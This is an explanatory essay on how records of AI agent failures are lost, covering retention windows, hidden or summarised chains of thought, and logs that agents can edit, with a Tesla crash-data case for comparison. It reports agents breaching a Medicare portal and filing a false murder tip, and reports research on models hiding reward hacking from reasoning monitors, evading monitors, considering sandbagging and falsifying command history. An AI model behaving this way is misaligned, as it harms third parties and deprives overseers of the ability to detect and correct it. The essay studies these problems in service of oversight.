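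The investigators told reporters that they could still find the cause by other means. The crew had reported a bird strike by radio, and within a month the investigators had identified feathers and blood from Baikal teal, a migratory duck, in both engines. They also had the wreckage, video of the landing and everything the recorders had saved before the final minutes. But the recorders could not show what the crew said and did in those minutes, or why the aircraft touched down without its wheels.

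A battery fixes this weakness by letting the voice recorder keep recording when the aircraft's electrical system fails, and the FAA notes that the latest recorders have one. The United States began to require about ten minutes of backup power for voice recorders on new aircraft in 2010, but the Jeju aircraft dated from 2009.

Software can fail in the same way if its log depends on the process it describes. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent holds its trace in working memory and writes it to disk when each job ends. If the agent crashes halfway through a payment, the trace disappears and only the bank's record remains. An agent that writes each step to a separate machine before taking the next one would leave a trace up to the crash. It would also run a little more slowly, which is why the first design tempts developers.

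### How long a record has to last

Evidence in a rolling log survives only if somebody notices the failure and stops the deletion before the retention window closes. At Portland everybody on board noticed at once, but the audio was still lost because nobody stopped the recorder. At San Francisco the airline noticed too late. A simple model shows how the length of the window affects the problem of late detection.

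Let *w* be the retention window and *m* the average delay before somebody discovers a failure. Assume that an undiscovered failure is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however old it is. Delays then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the share of failures discovered while the record still exists is

1 − e^(−*w*/*m*)

If the average delay is 60 days, a 30-day window preserves the record in about 39% of cases, since 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39. A 180-day window preserves it in about 95%. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the distribution of delays for AI agents.

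The share of records preserved depends only on the ratio of the retention window to the average detection delay, so halving the delay helps as much as doubling the window. A company that cut its average delay from 60 days to ten would preserve 95% of its records with a 30-day window. A company with good reasons to delete data early can therefore spend money on monitoring instead of storage.

The model assumes that all failures are equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that half are obvious and take ten days to discover on average, while the other half are subtle and take 110. The overall average is still 60 days, but the two kinds fare very differently:

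| Retention window | All failures alike (average 60 days) | Obvious failures (average 10 days) | Subtle failures (average 110 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 days | 39% | 95% | 24% |
| 90 days | 78% | Almost 100% | 56% |
| 180 days | 95% | Almost 100% | 81% |

If records were kept for 30 days, investigators would have them for nearly all the obvious failures but only a quarter of the subtle ones. Anyone who studied only the surviving records would wrongly conclude that the system mostly fails in obvious ways, and could not discover the mistake from those records.

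People also tend to discover real failures on a schedule, through an audit, a monthly statement or an overdue bill. In the invoice case, the supplier called after 21 days and the payment log lasted 14. If discovery took 21 days on average and followed the exponential pattern, a 14-day window would preserve the log about half the time. If suppliers always wait three weeks before chasing a bill, a 14-day window would never preserve the log, but a 22-day window always would. A company that knows how its failures are usually discovered can choose its window accordingly.

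The largest omission is the failures that nobody discovers. If only half of all failures are discovered, keeping records for 180 days provides usable evidence for less than half of them. Keeping the records for ten years would barely improve on that unless somebody looked for the undiscovered failures.

### Retention windows in AI services

AI providers decide how long to keep records mainly to protect privacy and detect abuse. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept the text that developers sent through its API (the interface that lets other software use a model), along with the model's replies, for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers could arrange "zero data retention", under which OpenAI did not store that text in its abuse logs. ChatGPT users could open temporary chats, which OpenAI deleted within 30 days. Companies often revise these terms, so an investigator has to find out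 which ones applied on the day of the incident.

If discovery takes 60 days on average, the provider will still have its copy in about two cases in five under a 30-day default, and in none under zero retention. Many customers have good reasons to choose zero retention. A hospital may not want a copy of its patients' notes on another company's servers, and it can still keep its own. But the record can be lost when each party assumes that the other has it. The wholesaler's software vendor might turn on zero retention to reassure its clients without storing anything itself, and then no copy of the text that reached the model would exist.

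Some providers keep suspicious material for longer. In 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its systems had flagged them as breaking its usage rules. Like the airbag trigger in a car's data recorder, this protects only the records of events that set it off. A classifier built to catch people who misuse a model may not flag an agent that pays a forged invoice, in which case the record of that conversation would expire on the ordinary schedule.

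Customers' own logs often contain less than they expect. Many agent frameworks report their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI record details such as the model's name, the time taken and the number of tokens, but by default they leave out the prompts and replies, because these can be long and may contain personal information. A developer who never changes the setting can prove that the agent called the model at 14:06 and used 2,300 tokens, but not what the invoice said. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's runtime logs are deleted after 24 hours. Under the same assumption, about one failure in sixty would be discovered before the logs were deleted.

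The 180-day window in the calculation is close to the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act. Whether six months is enough depends on how long discovery takes, and two incidents in 2026 provide some dates.

### Noticing and telling

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Somebody at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after retrospectively reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

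The second incident began on 18 July. Anthropic was having its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

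| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company noticed | By 12 August, within 54 days | 28 September, after 72 days |
| Company told those affected | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

The two companies' total delays were almost the same, but they came at different stages. Once Anthropic knew about the tip, it took little more than a week to tell the police. OpenAI noticed its breach sooner but then took about a month to disclose it. Critics tended not to separate the delay in noticing from the delay in reporting. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the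 tip (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Albanese's complaint fits OpenAI's month-long delay in reporting well. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring could have saved ten weeks, while a stricter reporting deadline would have saved a few days at most.

The two delays also put different records at risk. The company that runs the agent holds the trace and has to keep it until the company notices the incident. Both traces would have been lost if they were kept for only 30 days. Keeping them for 60 days would have saved only the Medicare trace, and 90 days would have saved both. These were the companies' own test and training runs, and the companies had evidently kept the records long enough. If a customer's agent had done the same thing through an API with a 30-day default, the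 provider would have had no record of it by the time anyone looked.

The victim's records have to last longer because the victim cannot start saving them until somebody tells it about the breach. Suppose Services Australia kept the portal's server logs for 60 days. The entries for 19 June would have expired on 18 August, six days after OpenAI had written up the breach and 23 days before it sent the email. The agency would have had no independent way to check OpenAI's assurance that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. A company that delays notice can thus preserve its own evidence while the victim's expires.

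Notification also takes time. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and staff opened the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email arrived. These delays were short compared with the preceding twelve weeks, but a server that kept its logs for 90 days would have deleted the entries for 19 June on 17 September, two days after staff confirmed the vulnerability and two days before the prime minister's office heard of it.

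The Philadelphia police were luckier with their records. After Anthropic called, they found the submission among the website's stored tips, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They could confirm from their own files that the tip existed and had not misled a detective. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this group of incidents as minimal, and in this case, at least, the police had a record to compare with that account.

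### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aviation settled on 25 hours because late discoveries there usually come only hours after the event. Somebody on the aircraft or in the control tower has normally seen what happened, and the recording survives if word reaches the right person before the recorder overwrites it. Each country also has one regulator that can set a single minimum for every airliner on its register, and there are few enough aircraft for the FAA to estimate the cost of each new recorder individually. Nobody sets a common retention period for AI agents' logs, and a developer can start a thousand agents in an afternoon.

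A plane crash is also obvious, whereas an agent that submits a false tip finishes its task and moves on to the next web page, leaving a log entry that looks much like those around it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search behind an earlier disclosure that a misconfigured test environment had connected models to the open internet. The search found four incidents, or about one in every 120 million transcripts. Reading all 481 million at one a minute without a break would take a person about 900 years, so a search on this scale depends on software and on someone having thought of what to look for.

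Near misses such as the one at San Francisco are a closer match to AI incidents than crashes are, because they too can pass unnoticed. But even with near misses, investigators turn to the recorder after somebody has reported an event. OpenAI and Anthropic instead learned of the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip by searching old records. In the retention calculation, discovery doesn't depend on the log, but in these two cases it did. If OpenAI had deleted its traces after 30 days, the August review would have had no June runs to examine, and the Australian government, which had not detected the breach in twelve weeks, might never have learned of it.

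## Reasoning that is discarded, hidden or never written down

A list of tool calls can prove that an agent did something, but it seldom shows why. Investigators turn to the chain of thought for an explanation, but developers have several reasons to leave it out of the record.

A language model produces text one token at a time, running a fixed series of calculations on the text so far for each token. Even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in one such step, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* A reasoning model instead writes intermediate results on a scratchpad and feeds them back in as input. While handling an invoice, it might write that the account number differs from the one on file, then use that line to work out what the company's rules require. On hard tasks the text is therefore part of the calculation, which makes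 it better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards.

### One payment with three possible causes

Suppose the wholesaler's agent works under a written rule: "Confirm any change of bank details before paying." The forged email contains a line of white text on a white background, which no clerk would see, stating that the accounts team has already confirmed the change. The log of the agent's actions reads:

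- 10:41: opened the email and the attached invoice
- 10:42: looked up the supplier in the database
- 10:42: replaced the supplier's bank details
- 10:43: paid £18,400 to the new account

Three different causes could produce this log, so the log doesn't show which one did. The inputs don't either, because the email contained the hidden line whether or not it had any effect.

| Cause | What the chain of thought might contain | Where the investigation goes next |
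|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The supplier's email confirms the new details, so the rule is satisfied | To whoever wrote an ambiguous rule |
| Injected instruction | Accounts has already confirmed the change, so no check is needed | To the vendor, whose software let text in an email stand in for an approval |
| Knowing violation | The rule requires confirmation, but that would delay the payment and nobody checks | To the model's provider, whose other customers may face the same risk |

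Here, "knowing violation" means only that the text includes the rule and then departs from it. The term does not imply that a model can intend anything in the human sense.

OpenAI has published a real example in which a model was instructed not to use code for its intermediate calculations. In its reasoning, the model wrote "there is no penalty for using code—they can't know?", then noted that the tool calls would be visible and decided to obey. A log of its actions would have shown that it followed the instructions, but not that it had considered whether it could break them undetected.

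People who test agents face the same problem, because most benchmarks record only whether the agent passed or failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what those results leave out. An agent can pass a bug-fixing task by copying the repair from the project's version history. One coding agent may fail a task through a small syntax error and another by deleting a whole branch of the code, and both score zero. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 produced reasoning about whether to underperform before it gave an honest answer, and its score would have been the same without that reasoning.

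Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to log everything the agent received, each step it took, and how the grader judged the result. They consider the agent's reasoning especially important because it often shows intent before any action does. They tried the method on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline help desk, where one measure of reliability is whether an agent completes the same task in all five attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered leading agents' results on that measure by nearly 50%. They also found failures in the logs that the scores did not show and that would probably be catastrophic in real use.

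### Summaries, sealed blocks and short answers

In the simplest case, a chain of thought is lost because the vendor's software doesn't store it. The software acts on the model's answer and discards the rest of the response. Often, though, the vendor never receives the full reasoning.

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. It later let developers receive the reasoning as an encrypted block, which their software stores and sends back with the next request so the model can continue where it stopped. Anthropic showed raw reasoning when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With the Claude 4 models that May, it began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning and returned the full text only in encrypted form.

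Google made a similar change. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on Google's forum, a developer complained that Google had replaced Gemini's detailed thinking with a summary and that the original remained only as an encrypted "thought signature". According to Google Cloud's documentation, some requests fail with an error if the developer's software doesn't send the signatures back.

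In the invoice case, a summary might read "Checked the supplier's details and processed the payment", which fits all three causes. An encrypted block preserves more, possibly all of the reasoning, but the wholesaler can't read it. Saving the block is still worthwhile because the provider could decrypt it later, voluntarily or under a court order, if it has kept the key.

In 2024, OpenAI said it hid its model's reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the reasoning. The competitive concern is that a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, and worked reasoning teaches a model more than bare answers do. The forum developer suspected Google of the same motive. For monitoring, OpenAI wanted the model to write freely, so it did not want to train the reasoning to comply with its content policies,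 and it was unwilling to show users reasoning that had not been trained this way.

These are good reasons not to publish every chain of thought. They are much weaker reasons to refuse an investigator, who needs the text of one run, whereas a rival would want the text of thousands of runs.

Long runs also lose reasoning because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent that has worked for hours reaches that limit, its software replaces the earlier text with a summary, and the agent continues from there. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it released in November 2025, to work through several rounds of this summarizing.

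Suppose a clerk gives the agent a list of suppliers in the morning and says it is provisional. The software later summarizes the morning's work as "the clerk supplied the list of suppliers", and the agent then pays everyone on the list. An investigator with only the original conversation would think the agent had ignored the clerk, while one with only the summary wouldn't know about the warning. Both records are needed to show that summarizing caused the mistake, so the software has to save the summary as well as the original, which it must save before replacing it.

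Customers can also choose to have a model reason less. Providers generally charge for reasoning tokens as they do for the answer, so the output for a 50-token answer that follows 1,500 tokens of reasoning costs 31 times as much as the answer alone. Google Cloud lists three thinking levels for Gemini 4 Argon, with the middle one as the default. Some smaller Gemini models also have a "minimal" level that uses as few thinking tokens as possible. Less reasoning saves time and money on routine work, but it leaves little to read after a failure.

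*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, examined how well one model can detect another's misbehaviour from its reasoning. It scored monitors by multiplying the share of bad behaviour they caught by the share of innocent behaviour they cleared, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but cost more to run. A developer can therefore get better evidence by paying more for every request, but the benefit appears only when something goes wrong.

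### Reasoning in numbers

Models also do part of their work in a form that nobody can read. Between one token and the next, a model processes long lists of numbers, then reduces the result to a single token. A choice among 200,000 tokens carries at most about 18 bits of information (log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6). An internal list of 10,000 16-bit numbers holds 160,000 bits, roughly 9,000 times as much.

These sizes are illustrative, but they show why it is attractive to let a model pass its numbers forward directly instead of reducing each step to a word. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". An investigator could save the numbers, at 20 kilobytes a token for a single layer, or 20 gigabytes for a run of a million tokens, but nobody yet knows how to read them reliably as an account of why the model acted.

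Recurrent depth is a limited step in this direction. An ordinary model runs each of its layers once per token. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some layers several times. If a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them three times, it does 180 layers' worth of calculation before producing the next token. This lets the model do more calculation between one written step and the next.

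On 1 September 2026, *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used this technique in GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days later. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) says the technique is attractive because it can reduce the computing power each prompt needs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

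That is far from neuralese, and some early critics softened their view after Pachocki's reply. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about rivals who might copy the technique and take it further. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was in an awkward position because he had co-signed a warning on this subject a year earlier. That paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), was written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

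Astra's written reasoning became less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to Astra's greater intelligence rather than its architecture.

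Later research partly supports this explanation but does not rule out the architecture as a cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without written reasoning when their underlying model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architectural changes had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (Draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

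What developers can do about the problem depends on its cause. They can avoid looping a model's layers, but they are unlikely to stop improving its predictions, which is the main purpose of early training. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it did not define the limit. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work* (2026) describes preparations for losing readable reasoning altogether. If that happens, the company expects to rely on AI control, which means restricting what a model can do and monitoring it in case training has failed to make it safe.

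Greenblatt, who helped investigate a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI hosting company Hugging Face, wrote that the team had been "heavily reliant on chain-of-thought". In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warned that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. UK AISI counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of the oversight at risk.

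### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also remove evidence from reasoning that a model still writes and a company still stores. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and an automatic grader rewards the better ones. Some attempts exploit the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, the model may write code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Developers want to penalise reward hacking, but the effect of the penalty depends on what information the grader receives.

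Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words associated with hacking, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

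Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in line with those features to 126. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have increased from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Cheating would have grown by about a quarter, but anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had more than halved.

The model could reduce the penalty by stopping taking shortcuts or by stopping writing about them, and the penalty evidently encouraged some of the latter. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this interpretation. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

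OpenAI had already produced this effect deliberately in experiments for *CoT Monitoring* (2025). Its researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without leaving those signs. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers its own trouble with chains of thought being exposed to grading pressure, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

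When a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, the trace has no gaps but is uninformative. To judge how far to trust the trace, an investigator also needs a record of whether any grader could see the model's reasoning during training, and for how long.

A model's reasoning may be misleading even if the company keeps graders from seeing it. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), researchers at UK AISI, led by Sid Black, trained open models on programming problems. In some runs they added a commonly used penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before training. Those models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty plausibly preserved the style of the original reasoning while the reward changed the solution.

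Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to acknowledge when a cue in the question had influenced it, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking. Undetected hacks made up 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that had not first been trained to acknowledge cues. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning that carried more information about the model's final output. This improved three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, and it did not require a monitor, which the models could have learned to evade.

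### Whether the text reflects the cause

Even a complete chain of thought can mislead an investigator, because it may omit what drove the behaviour or substitute a more respectable reason. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the real influences on an answer. They test for this by introducing a known influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer that appeared to come from unauthorised access to a system. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and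 DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The team also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer was reliably rewarded. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The hints were easy to use, however, and a model can copy a supplied answer without working anything out on the scratchpad. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this explanation in August 2025 with a similar design but harder hints, which a model had to work through in several steps to extract the answer. When the hints were too complex for the models to use without written reasoning, the reasoning almost always revealed that the models had used them.

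The two results are consistent, and they affect how an investigator can interpret reasoning that doesn't mention an influence. Suppose the evidence so far gives a 50% chance that the hidden line in the email influenced the wholesaler's agent, and that the reasoning would cite the line 1% of the time even if it had no influence. The table uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of influence after the investigator reads the reasoning.

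| How often reasoning mentions a real influence | Probability of influence if the text mentions it | Probability of influence if the text is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with easy hints | 96% | 43% |
| 39%, as for R1 with easy hints | 98% | 38% |
| 99%, an assumed figure for tasks that need written reasoning | 99% | 1% |

A mention in the agent's reasoning is strong evidence in every row, but the lack of one is strong evidence only in the last. The hidden line would have been easy to act on, so the vendor could not rule out an injection just because the agent's reasoning did not mention it. If the agent had instead split the payment into several parts, a long chain of thought with no sign of planning would point to an innocent explanation, because splitting a payment to stay under an approval limit takes planning.

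The 1% is an assumption, and it depends on the model not writing misleading reasoning when told to. That looked safe in March 2026, when OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about what to write in their chains of thought and found them surprisingly bad at it. Models that had received more training after the initial stage did worse. By November, OpenAI researchers were reporting that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at following such instructions. Astra's safety overview describes tests in which the model evaded monitors after OpenAI had pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that tasks requiring such reasoning still leave signs. The hint studies of 2025 used much weaker models, so their percentages may be a poor guide to current models.

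Investigators can check an agent's reasoning against other records, just as courts compare documents with the testimony of witnesses who may forget or lie. If the agent wrote that accounts confirmed the change, the approvals log should contain the confirmation. If it wrote that the account numbers matched, the trace should contain the lookup and the number it returned. The cheating models in the UK AISI study described honest work, but their code showed the cheating. Reading the reasoning alongside the actions also catches more cheating than reading the actions alone. In *CoT Monitoring*, a monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

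The hint studies also suggest a test that does not rely on the agent's own explanation. An investigator could run the wholesaler's agent 100 times on the original email and 100 times on a copy without the white text. If the agent paid 90 times with the white text and 10 times without it, the text made a large difference, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning. If it paid 90 times in both cases, the white text was probably not the cause, and the rule or the model deserves a closer look. The test requires the exact email, the instructions and tools in use that day, and the same version of the model, which the provider may have since withdrawn.

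## Who holds the record and who can change it

To rerun the wholesaler's agent, an investigator needs the vendor's settings and the provider's model, and either company may have to pay for the loss if the test implicates it. A court can order whoever holds a record to produce it, but the order achieves little if the company believes it has nothing to produce. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla incorrectly told the plaintiffs that it did not have the most important data.

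### The snapshot from Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's limit for that road, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

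The car's computer packed its data on the crash into a single compressed file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui use court records to reconstruct what happened next. The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, and an automated message confirmed that it had arrived. Moments later the car "unlinked" its own copy, which marked it for deletion. Unlinked data stay on the chip until the computer overwrites them.

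About two months later David Riso, an investigator for the Florida Highway Patrol, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the meeting. The snapshot was in the Autopilot computer, but the technician focused on the one running the central screen, and gave Riso a drive of data that he described as corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. An expert for the plaintiffs told the jury that switching the computer on could start a software update, which might have overwritten the snapshot.

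Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued the next year. In May 2023 the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and an "augmented video", which Tesla can make from a snapshot to show what a car detected and planned to do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla normally lists a snapshot under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer and files its contents under the ID of the trip. Tesla said it searched for both IDs, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It did find video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs.

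In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly, and after long negotiations he worked from a forensic copy instead. That October he found the snapshot within minutes, and the message confirming that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

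### What the data showed

In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and it plans a path through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said the recovered logs held two minutes of radar data, and that the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds at that speed. If they were right, at least one Tesla with radar saved its readings, which strengthens the case that removing the sensor can deprive investigators of evidence.

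The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) adds that the car neither warned McGee of the obstacles nor applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, without giving a reason. Tesla's records also contained 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned the car. He often responded by shifting into park and back into drive, then resuming Autopilot. Only Tesla could have noticed this pattern before the crash, and it did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

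Both sides relied on the video at trial. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car failed to warn him the road was ending. McGee had testified that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash. The parties still disagreed about whether his foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

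In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla. News reports gave the damages as either $329 million, as in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, or $243 million. The larger figure combines about $129 million in compensation with $200 million in punitive damages. The smaller figure is Tesla's share, because Tesla pays only 33% of the compensation, a little over $42 million, plus the punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

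In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that evidence about the missing data was prejudicial and that the judge should not have let the jury hear it. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has since appealed, and has settled several other cases over fatal crashes, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*.

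Business and legal groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict, and lists the case as pending.

### What the design did and what people did

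Within moments of the crash, McGee's car uploaded a snapshot and deleted its own copy. This left the only easily readable copy with a company that was likely to become a defendant. Uploading protects the evidence if the car burns or sinks, and deleting the car's copy frees space for new data. An EDR's record, by contrast, stays in the car, where police can download it.

Tesla had received a complete copy, so this design did not by itself make the evidence unavailable. If Tesla had produced that copy in 2023, nobody would have needed the chip. Tesla's staff decided where to look, and they treated two missing index entries as proof that the snapshot had never arrived. A separate list of everything the servers received would have let the staff distinguish a file that never arrived from one they had misplaced.

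An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy of the data in the central database. Law360 reports that a Tesla engineer had no explanation for how the data was permanently deleted or moved. This testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement that it had the data all along, unless a second copy survived elsewhere on its servers.

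The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" data that helped its defence. In April 2025, before the trial, Bloom had found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce the evidence, but was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld it or tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for obtaining and testing the data, but declined to punish the company by deciding the case against it.

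Outsiders can do little to check Tesla's explanation, because Tesla also held the records most likely to show who removed the file and why. Greentheonly said that Tesla has tightened access to its cars' crash data and that he could not extract a snapshot from a similar crash today. Tighter access can protect owners from thieves and snoops, but it also makes crash victims more dependent on the manufacturer to search for the data.

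### Logs that the system can write to

Suppose the wholesaler obtains the vendor's log, which records a clerk's approval of the new bank details. The clerk denies approving them. If the agent or one of the vendor's administrators could have edited the log after the payment, the entry is weak evidence, because an altered log can look exactly like an unaltered one. This also hurts honest vendors, who cannot prove that their logs are accurate.

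The risk is greater with agents than with most software, because many agents need permission to create and change files, sometimes on the same machine that stores their logs. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) cites an investigation which found that some OpenAI agents had developed ways to misrepresent their own command history. The obvious precaution is to have separate software write the log on a machine that the agent cannot reach, though administrators could still alter it.

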